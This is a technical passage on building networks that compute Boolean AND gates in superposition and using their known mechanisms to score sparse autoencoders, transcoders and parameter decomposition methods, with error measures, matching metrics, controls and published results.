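The results should include the largest readout error, the average error, the share of inputs with any wrong gate, and the number of wrong gates on each failing input. A low average error does not guarantee that the code keeps the features distinct. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes a code that repeats one set of d perpendicular directions several times. Its average squared interference is the lowest possible for its size, but features that share a direction cannot be told apart.

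### Too many features, and features that occur together

Testing a network on inputs with more present features than it was designed for shows whether it degrades gradually or fails suddenly. In the random code, the noise grows gradually. Raising the number of present features from 10 to 15 raises the last threshold in the table from 1,370 to about 2,250 dimensions. Adler and Shavit's network for two present features can fail abruptly when a third is present, because its switch neuron can then erase true gates. The test should also cover inputs with fewer present features, since some readouts are scaled for a fixed number.

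Independent random features are a poor model of the inputs to later layers. If x₁ ∧ x₂ and x₁ ∧ x₃ are both true, then x₂ ∧ x₃ must also be true, so the outputs of a layer that computes all three are not independent. Correlation can also make a rare failure common. In the layer described earlier, with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, nearly 60 combinations of a pair and a third feature gave a false readout of at least 0.5. Random inputs seldom contain one of these combinations, but if the features in one of them usually occur together, the same gate will usually be wrong.

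*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that the average squared error of a linear readout depends on the input distribution only through how often each feature and each pair of features is present. Matching these frequencies in the test therefore gives the right average error, but the failure rate can still be wrong because it can also depend on larger combinations of features. For a layered circuit, it is safer to sample inputs to the first layer and test each later layer on the bits that the exact circuit produces.

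### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An adversary who knows the code can cause much larger errors than random inputs do. In the million-feature example, the adversary turns on a gate's first input but not its second, then turns on the nine other features whose directions have the largest dot products with the sum of the gate's two directions. With 2,190 dimensions, the gate's value should rise from 1 to about 2.2, which is higher than the noise-free value of a true AND. This works for a typical gate, even though the network gets every gate right on about 90% of random inputs. The search takes one pass through the features for each gate, so a builder can easily include it in the test.

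Li and colleagues prove that, with the midpoint cutoff, protecting against every such input takes on the order of s²·log m dimensions when s grows far more slowly than m. Protecting against random inputs takes only on the order of s·log m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that s²·log m is also enough to read the features themselves to within a fixed error on every sparse input. The proof draws random directions and bounds the largest overlap between any two of them, so the sum of the overlaps on an input stays small even if they all add in the same direction.

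For ANDs with a cutoff of 3/2, the same argument gives about 80,000 dimensions for 10 features out of a million. That is enough but may be more than necessary, since the nine-feature attack stops working on a typical gate at about 13,000 dimensions.

When an attack succeeds, a better readout might fix the problem. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives an exact test of whether one can for the input features, but not for their ANDs. For each feature, a linear program finds the smallest number of present features at which no weighted sum and cutoff can detect that feature correctly on every input. If the network must handle that many present features, the builder has to change the code. Running this program for every feature is practical in a code with 50 dimensions but not in one with 400.

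### False ones and missing ones

Whether an error is a false 1 or a missing 1 helps to locate its cause. In the basic output-code network, the weights that carry the features are never negative, so interference can only raise a neuron's value. Adler and Shavit's proofs therefore mainly show that outputs that should be 0 do not become 1. A false 1 in a test probably comes from overlapping codes, and the builder can redraw them or widen the layer. A missing 1 more likely comes from a mistake in the construction, such as sending an input to the wrong neurons. In the full network, it can also come from the switch, or from having too few copies to separate a gate's inputs from the other present features.

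Gaussian codes and weights with random signs can produce both false 0s and false 1s. With the cutoff at 3/2, almost all the errors in the million-feature example are false 1s, which suggests that the cutoff is too low.

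## Listing the planted mechanisms

A decomposition method returns matrices, so the builder has to write the planted gates as matrices to compare them. This is easy in the chosen-gate network because the builder keeps its large factor matrices as a key. Adler and Shavit published those factors, and the requirements for a good decomposition come from other papers. The list of mechanisms, the checks against the requirements and the numerical examples are derived from this published material.

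The first small matrix is W₀ = C₀D₀. Let r_j be row j of D₀, which estimates input feature j, and let c_j be column j of C₀, which marks the neurons that the feature feeds. Then

W₀ = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c_m r_m.

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads the estimate of one feature and writes it to that feature's neurons. The second small matrix, W₁ = C₁D₁, splits in the same way into one piece per gate:

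W₁ = v₁q₁ + v₂q₂ + … + v_m' q_m'.

Here q_i is the row of D₁ that averages over gate i's neurons, and v_i is the column of C₁ that holds the gate's code in the next layer.

With 10,000 gates, 20,000 features and 4,000 neurons, W₀ has 20,000 pieces and W₁ has 10,000, although neither matrix can have a rank above 4,000. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard factorisations such as the singular value decomposition find no more pieces than the matrix's rank. The paper uses a similar list for the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with one rank-one piece for each column of the weight matrix, and calls these pieces "reasonable candidates" for the model's true mechanisms.

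In the example, about 25 gates share each neuron's bias of −1, so the builder can't assign each bias to a single gate. The builder can instead treat all the biases as one component that is always active, as Braun and colleagues do. The last thresholding layer multiplies each neuron's value by −2, so its matrix is diagonal and has one piece per neuron.

### Checking the list against the requirements

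Braun and colleagues require that the pieces add up to the network's weights, that the network needs few of them on any one input, and that each piece is simple, which they measure mainly by its rank. Later methods also require that removing the inactive pieces in any combination leaves the outputs unchanged (*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, 2026).

The planted pieces add up to the weights by construction, and each has rank one. The number of pieces the network needs depends on which features are present. Suppose each feature enters one gate. When only feature j is present, its neurons output 0 with or without its piece, so the network doesn't need that piece. When both inputs of a gate are present, the network needs their two pieces in W₀ and the gate's piece in W₁. When two features from different gates are present, it needs none.

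Many more pieces respond to the input than the network needs. With two features present, about 1,000 of the 20,000 rows of D₀ give a nonzero estimate for an absent feature, usually 0.1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the general point that superposition causes more interactions than matter for the output.

The basic output-code network also meets the fourth requirement. Its weights are never negative, so restoring any part of a removed piece can only raise the values that reach the final threshold. Any partial removal therefore gives values between those of the full network and those of the needed pieces alone. If the full network gives the right bits, both extremes round to the same answer, and so do all values in between.

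This argument fails for codes with random signs, such as those in Hänni and colleagues' correction layer. Suppose a neuron collects errors from 156 absent features, each typically 0.009 in size. Their signs differ, so they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.11, well below the rounding limit of 1/3. If an adversary removes the pieces with negative errors, the total rises to about 0.56 and the neuron no longer rounds correctly. So the true list can fail when an adversary chooses which inactive pieces to remove. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which trains against such removals, also warns that complete robustness to them is not necessarily desirable.

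How the builder lists the switch in Adler and Shavit's full network also affects which pieces count as needed when two super-heavy features are present. If the builder leaves the switch's negative entries in the pieces of the gates it shuts off, the network needs none of those pieces on these inputs. If the builder lists the switch separately, removing it alone turns on many false gates, although removing it together with those gates' pieces does no harm. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* counts pieces as needed if they can be removed only jointly, so listing the switch separately increases the number of needed pieces on these inputs.

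### One piece per input or one per gate

The same network can have more than one list of planted mechanisms. In the six-neuron athlete network from *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, the inputs for Babe and Ruth feed the same three neurons, so their columns in the weight matrix are identical. The builder can list one piece for each name, or a single piece that adds the two inputs and sends the sum to the three neurons. Both the 16 name pieces and the eight pair pieces sum exactly to the weight matrix.

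The same happens in the chosen-gate network when two inputs, j and k, feed only gate i. Both of their columns equal the gate's output code, o_i, so the two pieces merge:

c_j r_j + c_k r_k = o_i(r_j + r_k).

The right-hand side still has rank one. Other splits are exact too, such as o_i(0.7r_j + 0.2r_k) plus o_i(0.3r_j + 0.8r_k).

Listing one piece per gate fits the published requirements better here than listing two. The network needs a gate's two input pieces on exactly the same inputs, so merging them reduces the number of needed pieces from two to one without raising the rank.

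Merging can also combine circuits that should stay separate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the example of ping-pong superposition, in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of width 21 and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, so the sum of each group also has rank one. An active circuit needs one piece whether or not its group is merged, so counting needed pieces does not favor separating the eight. The paper reports signs of this problem in its language model, where some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

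Its remedy is an extra penalty on pieces that are needed on many inputs. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for a piece that is fully needed on n inputs is n·log₂(1 + n). If each of eight circuits is active on 10 inputs, the penalty is about 507 for the merged piece and 277 in total for the eight separate pieces, so it favours splitting them. For a gate that is true on 10 inputs, the penalty is about 35 for one merged piece and 69 for two input pieces, so it favours merging. The builder can use the same rule to choose which mechanisms to list.

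The choice is harder when a feature enters several gates. If the output codes of those gates have no neurons in common, the list with one piece per gate is still exact. If two of the codes share a neuron, Adler and Shavit's matrix has a 1 at that neuron, but the gate pieces add up to 2. With 10 gates per feature and 10 neurons per code, this affects about one neuron per feature. The builder can redraw the codes until the overlaps disappear, or put the difference in a remainder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls this remainder a Δ-component and requires that it be removable on every input. Removing it here makes the shared neuron fire when the feature is present alone, which shifts two gate readouts by 1/10. The threshold removes this shift if the other noise is small enough.

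The inputs also affect which list needs fewer pieces. If four features are present and all six of their pairs are gates, listing by gate requires six pieces, while listing by input requires four. For heavy features, whose input codes don't depend on their gates, the builder should list W₀ by input.

A builder who wants the requirements to select input pieces can give each input feature its own second group of neurons, which copies the feature to the next layer. The columns of Babe and Ruth then differ, and their sum has rank two. When only Babe is present, the network needs one piece under either description. When both names are present, it needs two input pieces, or three if the builder lists the gate and the two copies separately.

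Grouping the pieces into larger components removes the ambiguity if each input feature has only one gate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits each matrix into rank-one pieces and leaves the grouping of pieces that are active together to a later step. With one gate per feature, the feature's piece, its partner's piece and the gate's piece in W₁ are always needed together, so they form one component. Its total weights are the same whether or not the builder has merged the input pieces. Grouping doesn't remove the ambiguity for a feature with several gates, because its piece is needed with different partners on different inputs.

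Knowing what task a network was trained on isn't enough to list its mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* studied a model trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues had split the model's output matrix into about one piece per function. The newer method found 50 pieces that were all active together, which the paper interprets as a single mechanism of rank 50. Its authors consider this answer more accurate, but they were originally unsure which of the two to expect.

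### The noise floor

Even when the list of mechanisms is correct, running only the active ones doesn't exactly reproduce the network's output, because removing the inactive ones also removes their interference. The resulting error is the baseline to expect from a correct decomposition. Braun and colleagues expected this error. In their toy model, keeping only the active feature's mechanism gives outputs "almost identical" to the original. For a second model, they argue that a perfect match would be undesirable, because the mechanism for one function should exclude interference from the others.

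The athlete network shows the effect in whole numbers. The invalid name Peyton Ruth scores 2, just below the threshold. If the builder keeps only the pieces of true pairs, none remain for this input and the score falls to 0, so the network still rejects the name but by a wider margin. Over all 64 combinations of names, the mean squared change in the score is 1.875. A constant score of 1.5 would have a lower mean squared error, 0.75, but it would reject all eight valid pairs, while the true list gets all 64 decisions right.

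The same problem appears in the chosen-gate network with 4,000 neurons. When one gate is true, its 10 neurons output about 1.25 each, of which 0.25 is interference from absent features. Keeping only the needed pieces lowers these outputs to about 1, which introduces an error of roughly 6% of the layer's total squared activation. The table compares three exact lists of rank-one pieces for W₀ when each feature enters one gate.

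| List for W₀ | Total pieces | Needed when one gate is true | Error in the layer's squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one piece per input | 20,000 | 2 | about 6% |
| one piece per gate | 10,000 | 1 | about 6% |
| one piece per neuron | 4,000 | about 10 | none |

The neuron list has no reconstruction error because a silent neuron stays silent when its weights are removed. But each piece in the list mixes the inputs of about 25 gates, so the pieces give little information about the mechanisms. Ranking these lists by reconstruction error alone would put the neuron list first, even though it is the least informative.

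The floor is much higher on inputs where no gate is true. Two features from different gates feed 20 neurons, and with the printed bias of −1, each neuron outputs about 0.25. All of this output is interference, so the true list reproduces none of it. Almost all random pairs of features come from different gates, because only one pair in 20,000 is a gate.

The error floor therefore depends on where the builder measures the error. If the noise is within the design limits, the full network and the needed pieces give the same bits after thresholding, so the floor is zero. A nonzero floor is visible only in earlier layers or in networks that output unrounded readouts. Thresholding also hides small changes to needed pieces. If both input pieces of a true gate are scaled to 7/8, its neurons output 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 3/4, which still rounds to 1. A correct decomposition can therefore score these pieces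 as slightly less than fully needed.

A method that trains its pieces to match unrounded outputs can lower its training loss by reproducing the interference. Braun and colleagues suspected this effect when the pieces they recovered from their toy model pointed in the right directions but were 7% to 11% too short.

Interference is also visible in the weights. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines an interference weight as an individual connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It also mentions another definition, the difference between a model's weights and the "real" ones. In the note's one-layer transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token favours "utions", though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

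In a hand-built network, the builder can calculate the difference in the first definition. If C is the matrix that stores the incoming features, their total effect on the neurons is

W₀C = C₀ + C₀(D₀C − I).

C₀ is the planted part and the other term is interference. In the example, a feature is meant to feed 10 neurons, but because the codes overlap, it reaches about 70% of the 4,000 neurons. More than 90% of the squared weight in W₀C is interference. This interference does little harm because it is spread over many neurons, where the bias of −1 usually removes it.

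### Gates that the network can read but does not use

In the layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs, the weight matrix is a sum of pieces, one per input, and none of the pieces corresponds to a gate. With 1,000 input features and 10,000 neurons, there are 1,000 pieces and 499,500 gates. The gates exist only as readout vectors, which the builder calculates from the weights and which are not part of the network.

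The distinction matters even more for Gaussian weights, which make every AND readable although nobody planted any. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe, a readout fitted to a network's activations, may detect a concept that the network never uses. They suggest this could explain why probes can read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale, and moving near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

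To plant gates in such a layer, the builder has to store some of the readouts in the next matrix. If q_i is the readout vector for a chosen gate and v_i is its code in the next layer, the matrix is the sum of the pieces v_i q_i, like W₁ in the chosen-gate network. A builder who stores 20,000 of the 499,500 readouts has 1,000 input pieces and 20,000 gate pieces to list. The other 479,500 gates are still readable from the first layer but have no pieces.

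Some of these unplanted gates may remain readable even after the second matrix, W₁. A sum of 20,000 pieces can be an invertible 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. If W₁ is invertible, any readout q of the first layer's activations a has an exact equivalent after W₁, because q·a = (qW₁⁻¹)·(W₁a). Only the next ReLU or threshold can discard the information, so finding a gate both before and after W₁ doesn't show that the network uses it.

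The network must also use each listed gate's result, so storing a readout isn't enough. If a gate's output enters no later gate and isn't one of the network's outputs, removing the gate's piece never changes the final bits. By the published definition, that piece is unnecessary on every input, so the builder should connect the gate to something downstream or leave it off the list.

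## Scoring a sparse decomposition against the planted mechanisms

The planted list contains directions, rank-one matrices and the inputs that need each of them. How much of this list a method can match depends on whether it decomposes the network's activations or its weights.

### Methods that decompose activations

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector h of one layer and rebuilds it from a large set of learned directions:

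z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is called a latent, and its direction is the matching column of D. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of z, so it rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents. On the gate layer of the chosen-gate network, the ideal autoencoder has one latent per gate, with the gate's output code as its direction. A perfect match to this ideal would show that the autoencoder had found the gates' values, but not how the network computes them.

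A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace computations through language models. For a planted gate, the ideal latent reads the sum of the two estimated bits, has a bias of −1 and writes to the gate's neurons, so the builder can compare both what it reads and where it writes with the list. However, a transcoder is a separate model that replaces the layer, and it may compute the same outputs in a different way. A cross-layer transcoder has even more freedom to do so, because each of its latents can also write to the outputs of later layers.

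### Methods that decompose weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. In the attribution-based method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, each component is a full set of matrices covering every layer. Training minimises three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss is the output error when only k components are active. The method uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output and keeps the k largest.
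- The simplicity loss adds up |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the active components, with p between 0 and 1. This favours matrices of low rank.

The user has to choose k, which is an average over a batch of inputs. In a planted network where each feature enters one gate, the right k is the average number of true gates per input. If k is too high, some inputs activate unnecessary components, and a single mechanism can spread over several components.

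Gradients also fail to rank the components when a network's outputs are exact. When a gate is clearly true, its thresholded output stays at 1 under any small change to the weights, so every gradient is 0. The builder would have to take gradients of the unrounded readouts instead.

The method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) replaces gradients with removal. Its components are rank-one pieces u_c v_c of single matrices. A small auxiliary network predicts each piece's causal importance g_c on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training multiplies each piece by a random number m_c between g_c and 1, then compares the output of the masked weights

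m₁u₁v₁ + m₂u₂v₂ + …

with the original output. A second version of this loss masks one layer at a time, and a faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the pieces close to the weights. The last loss adds up g_c^p, which pushes every importance towards 0. A piece can therefore have low importance at no cost only if the network tolerates its full or partial removal in random combinations with other unneeded pieces.

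This objective can provide a training signal through a thresholded gate. Suppose a gate is true and a single piece carries both of its inputs. Multiplying that piece by m changes the output of the gate's neurons from 1 to ReLU(2m − 1). After thresholding, the output is 0 for m below 5/8 and 1 for m above 7/8, and it rises between those values. If the piece's importance starts at 0, a quarter of the random masks fall in that range, and these push its importance up towards 7/8.

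Penalising importance also discourages splitting. If a parameter decomposition splits a needed piece into two halves, the network needs both, so the penalty roughly doubles. By contrast, when an autoencoder is penalised for the total size of its latents, the penalty is the same for one latent as for two half-size copies.

Goodfire's method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* keeps the random masks and adds adversarial ones, using gradient ascent to find masks that make the output as wrong as possible. The difference matters for codes with random signs, such as those in the correction layer. In the neuron considered earlier, random masks typically leave a total error of about 0.05 ± 0.03, while adversarial masks can push the error past the rounding limit. The true list for such a network would therefore score well on the stochastic objective and badly on the adversarial one.

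The method's other three losses penalize importance, pieces that many inputs need, and the size of the removable remainder. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes a variant that needs less compute because it decomposes only the mechanisms used on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in a catch-all matrix. A builder could use it to test a few gates before decomposing all 10,000.

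### Matching components to the list

The method has to be trained and its settings chosen without access to the planted list. A user who adjusts a penalty until the number of components matches the number of planted mechanisms has used information from that list. This is easy to avoid with hand-built networks, because the user can tune the settings on one network, then build another with new random codes and score the method on that one.

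The builder then compares each component with each planted piece. For two rank-one matrices, the cosine similarity is the product of the cosine between their write directions and the cosine between their read directions, so it is 1 only if both directions agree. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* matches components from different runs this way, then reports the two cosines separately to show which direction differs.

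Next, the builder pairs components with planted pieces one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to do this. A pair counts as a match if its cosine exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. The report should then give:

- the share of planted pieces with a match;
- the share of components without one, which are spurious;
- the cosines and the ratios of lengths for the matched pairs;
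- how often each component is active on inputs that need its planted piece, and on inputs that don't;
- the effect of removing each component.

Unused components should not count as spurious. In one run of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* on a model with five mechanisms, 15 of the 20 available components ended up with negligible size.

One-to-one pairing prevents a merged component from counting as several successes, but not all published recovery rates use it. Shi and colleagues describe one study of sparse autoencoders that paired one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and another that let several true directions match the same latent. They warn against treating the two studies' percentages as the same measure.

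Testing when a component is active requires chosen inputs rather than random ones. With 20,000 features, only one in 200 million random pairs makes a given gate true, so a component that is never active would match the planted piece almost perfectly. For each gate, the test should include both inputs together, each input alone, and each input with a feature from another gate. Because a needed piece may have an importance of only 7/8, the builder can count a piece as active when its importance is above 1/2.

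A component can have the right direction and still be inactive when it should be active. In a toy experiment by Bal (2026) that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 features each had a matching autoencoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the matching latents stayed inactive whenever their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded one.

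In the removal test, removing the component matched to a gate should switch the gate off on an input where it is true. On an input that doesn't need the component, removing it together with any other unneeded components should leave every output bit unchanged.

Braun and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that computes 100 functions, removing half of the components at a time. The output changed only slightly when they kept the components responsible for the current input, but the error rose substantially when they removed those components. The errors also formed two peaks, because some components held part of a second function. Matching by cosine similarity could miss such a partial merge.

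For the first layer, we can calculate the worst removal directly, without gradient ascent. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the masks, so removing every unneeded component with a negative contribution maximizes it, and removing every one with a positive contribution minimizes it. If every neuron stays within its tolerance at both extremes, no combination of removals in that layer can cause an error.

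### How splitting, merging and shrinkage appear

Published tests on toy networks mostly use two scores, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) and the mean L2 ratio (ML2R). For each input feature, the evaluator finds the component whose column for that feature is closest in direction to the same column of the weight matrix, then records the cosine similarity between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths. MMCS and ML2R are the averages of these values over the input features, and both are 1 for a perfect decomposition.

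These scores can also be 1 for a useless decomposition, because if a method returned the entire weight matrix as a single component, every column would match itself. The table shows this and other cases for a layer with 100 input features, each with its own coordinate. The planted list has one piece per feature, and each piece writes to 10 neurons with equal weights. The scores are averages over the affected features only.

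| What the method returns | MMCS | ML2R | Cosine of whole pieces | One-to-one result at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a planted piece, 10% too short | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | found |
| two half-size copies of a piece | 1 | 0.5 | 1 with each copy | one match, one spurious |
| a piece split into two sets of five neurons | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 with each part | missed, two spurious |
| two pieces with the same code, merged | 1 | 1 | 0.71 with each piece | both missed, one spurious |
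| the whole matrix as one component | 1 | 1 | 0.1 with each piece | all missed, one spurious |

The merged pair is an error only if the builder requires one piece per input. A list with one piece per gate can be equally exact, so the builder should score the decomposition against both lists. The merged piece has a cosine of 1 when scored against the gate list.

The more circuits a piece merges, the lower its cosine with each of them. If the ping-pong circuits merged in groups of eight, each merged piece would have a cosine of about 0.35 with each of its circuits, provided their unshared ends don't overlap. MMCS might not reveal this merging.

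Shrinkage can be a mild form of splitting. If the components add up to the original weights and one component is 10% too short, the missing 10% must be in other components or the remainder. Braun and colleagues attribute much of the shrinkage in their 100-function model to batches where k exceeded the number of features present, which spread single functions over several components.

### Controls

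Scoring random directions shows how high a score can be by chance. In small networks, chance scores can be very high. If five columns in a two-dimensional space are each matched to the nearest of 20 random rank-one components, the nearest is typically within about 9 degrees, which gives an MMCS of about 0.98. With 40 random components in 10 dimensions, the score is about 0.6. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, chance matches are negligible when whole pieces are compared, and even the best of 10,000 random components scores below 0.01.

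A stricter control uses random codes with as many neurons as the planted codes. If each code has 10 of the 4,000 neurons, the best match among 10,000 random codes typically shares two neurons with a given planted code, which gives a cosine of 0.2. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* uses a different baseline, the components' values before training.

Indirect measures of quality need such controls even more. Shi and colleagues describe how Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at their random starting values or kept their directions close to where they started. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

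A decomposition with one component per neuron tests whether a score measures more than reconstruction. It reproduces the gate layer exactly, but each component has a cosine of only about 0.07 with any of the gate pieces it mixes, so it should match none of them.

Scored against itself, the true list of mechanisms should have no missing or spurious pieces. Its reconstruction error gives the noise floor for other decompositions. If another decomposition beats the true list on a supposed measure of recovery, the measure is faulty. In an audit of autoencoder benchmarks, Shi and colleagues report that one score ranked a dictionary of true directions with exact coefficients below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

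The true list also helps explain why a method failed. The builder can compute the method's training loss on the planted pieces, using the known set of needed pieces as importances. If this loss is lower than the loss of the decomposition the method returned, the optimiser failed to find a better solution. If it is higher, the problem is the objective, which is minimised by a different decomposition, so longer training won't help.

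### Results on small trained networks

The main published tests use trained networks whose mechanisms researchers think they know. The simplest is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where the presumed mechanisms are the columns of the weight matrix. A harder version inserts an identity matrix between compression and reconstruction. Each cell of the table gives MMCS, then ML2R.

| Model | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
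|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | not recovered | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | not recovered | 1.000, 1.031 |

The model with 40 features is stronger evidence than the one with five, because the five-feature model has only two dimensions, where MMCS can be high by chance. Plots of the individual components also rule out the whole-matrix solution for the five-feature model.

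Braun and colleagues describe training the attribution-based method on the five-feature model as "very brittle", and it worked there only when they took the attributions from the decomposition instead of the original network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports consistent results across random seeds with less tuning. In the models with an identity matrix, its method found one piece per feature plus two or ten pieces for the identity. Many sets of rank-one pieces add up to the same identity matrix, so a scorer should compare the sum of these pieces with the matrix instead of matching each piece individually.

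A larger test uses the model with 50 neurons that approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that this model computes in superposition. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components because some become inactive during training, and found one for each function, with some shrinkage and mixing. The stochastic method found 100 pieces in the input matrix, one per function, that matched the original connections much more closely.

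This result depended on the strength of the importance penalty. When the penalty was too weak, a single feature activated many pieces of the input matrix. When it was too strong, the importances of needed pieces fell well below 1, and the output matrix split into about 100 pieces instead of 50. The reconstruction error also rose, so a user could notice the problem without knowing the true mechanisms.

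Spreading the same 50 neurons over two layers made the network harder to decompose, and more of the attribution-based components mixed two functions. The stochastic method still found one piece per function in each layer's input matrix, but the connections between pieces were slightly too strong, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* could not explain. The stochastic method also worked on a version with 51 neurons in three layers and 102 functions, while the attribution-based method worked poorly with more than two layers.

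*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* targeted three of the 100 functions and recovered exactly three mechanisms. The method needed as few as five available components per matrix and about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 steps for the full decomposition. The choice of inputs can change what it recovers. In the five-feature model with an identity matrix, targeting one feature recovered only the part of the matrix that this feature uses, while targeting three features recovered the whole matrix. Two mechanisms that are always active together in the target data can also merge, so a builder should include inputs that activate them separately.

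Sparse autoencoders have had much more variable results on synthetic data. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues that used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and as many latents as directions. A direction counted as found if its cosine similarity with a latent was above 0.8. When every feature was equally common, two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found only three directions, while a third type found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7% to 43%.

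### Failures that matching would reveal

Some decompositions reproduce a network's behaviour but miss its mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* demonstrates this with a small transformer that copies a number from its input. During training, the experimenters randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer had to learn to copy the number by itself. The decomposition then missed many of the attention pieces, because one copy of the mechanism is enough to produce the right answer. The paper finds hidden duplicates by looking for components whose removal barely affects the full network but does affect a network made only of the active components.

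Adler and Shavit's construction for more than two active features has the same weakness, because it computes each gate in many copies and caps their total at 1. When a gate is true in several copies, removing one leaves the total at 1, so a sparse decomposition may keep only one copy. The builder can count the gate as found if any copy has a match, or use the basic network, which has no copies.

Repeated training examples can cause the opposite error, a spurious mechanism. In a preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two ReLUs. On varied data, the transcoder recovered these ReLUs almost exactly. When one input with three coordinates equal to 1 made up 5% of the data, the transcoder added a latent for that input. Using this latent in place of three ordinary ones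 reduced the sparsity penalty, but the original layer had no such mechanism.

Olah removed the spurious latent by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the layer does, though some of the ordinary latents remained slightly distorted. This kind of error is hard to detect in a gate network that allows only two active features. The only input that makes a given gate true contains exactly its two features, so memorising that input looks the same as computing the gate. In a network designed for three or more active features, the builder can keep those two active and vary the others to help tell memorising from computing.

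Cross-layer transcoders can skip intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Four hand-set neurons in the first layer compute the parts of the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The transcoder reproduced the outputs on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. A one-to-one comparison of latents with planted mechanisms would list the second-layer AND as missing.

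### Tests on hand-built networks

That Boolean model is the closest published test to the one described here, but it has only five neurons and gives every value its own direction. No published study appears to score a sparse decomposition on a hand-built network that computes ANDs in superposition. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a circuit from interference when the interference is known. Braun and colleagues decomposed one hand-coded network, but it computes a gated trigonometric function. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) explains the mechanism of a trained network and includes a plan to use that network as a reference for these methods.

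Earlier work produced transformers with known algorithms. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. The weights are fully known, but by default the program's variables have separate directions, so a decomposition method doesn't have to untangle superposition. InterpBench (2024) trains transformers so that chosen parts carry out the steps of a known algorithm. Their weights are more like those of ordinary trained networks, but the ground truth covers only which parts perform which steps, not how to divide each weight matrix. In a hand-built AND network, many gates share neurons, and the pieces of each weight matrix are known.

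## What a score says about trained networks

A method that recovers hand-written mechanisms may still miss learned ones, because training can solve the same task in a different way. This is the main objection to using hand-built networks to score methods. Several groups have trained small networks on similar tasks and looked at the weights. Some closely resemble the hand-built ones, and others hardly at all.

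### Two trained AND layers

*Compressed Computation* trained a layer on the universal AND task, usually with 100 features, 1,000 neurons and exactly three features present. Each input then has three pairs with both features present, 291 with one and 4,656 with neither. The training loss gave these three groups equal total weight, so that the network could not do well by always outputting zero.

The network learned the dense two-valued weights described earlier rather than the sparse 0/1 weights of Hänni and colleagues, so every neuron contributed to every gate. This was true even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each gate its own. Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, is probably part of the reason. Splitting a signal equally among ten neurons incurs a tenth of the penalty of putting it all on one.

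Training the first layer also added little over leaving it random. With that layer frozen at random values, the trained readouts followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. When ten or more features were present, some networks stopped computing ANDs, and their readout for a pair was instead roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two bits.

Adler and colleagues found weights much closer to a construction. Their network had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output, which indicated whether any of eight ANDs was true. Each feature was an input to exactly one AND, and between two and six features were present at a time. A single output does not require a network to compute the gates separately, as the two-neuron name network shows for a similar task, but this network learned an output code for each gate. For example, features 3 and 11 both had positive weights into the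 same six neurons, and one of those neurons also served three other gates. Training produced this sharing even though one neuron per gate would have been enough.

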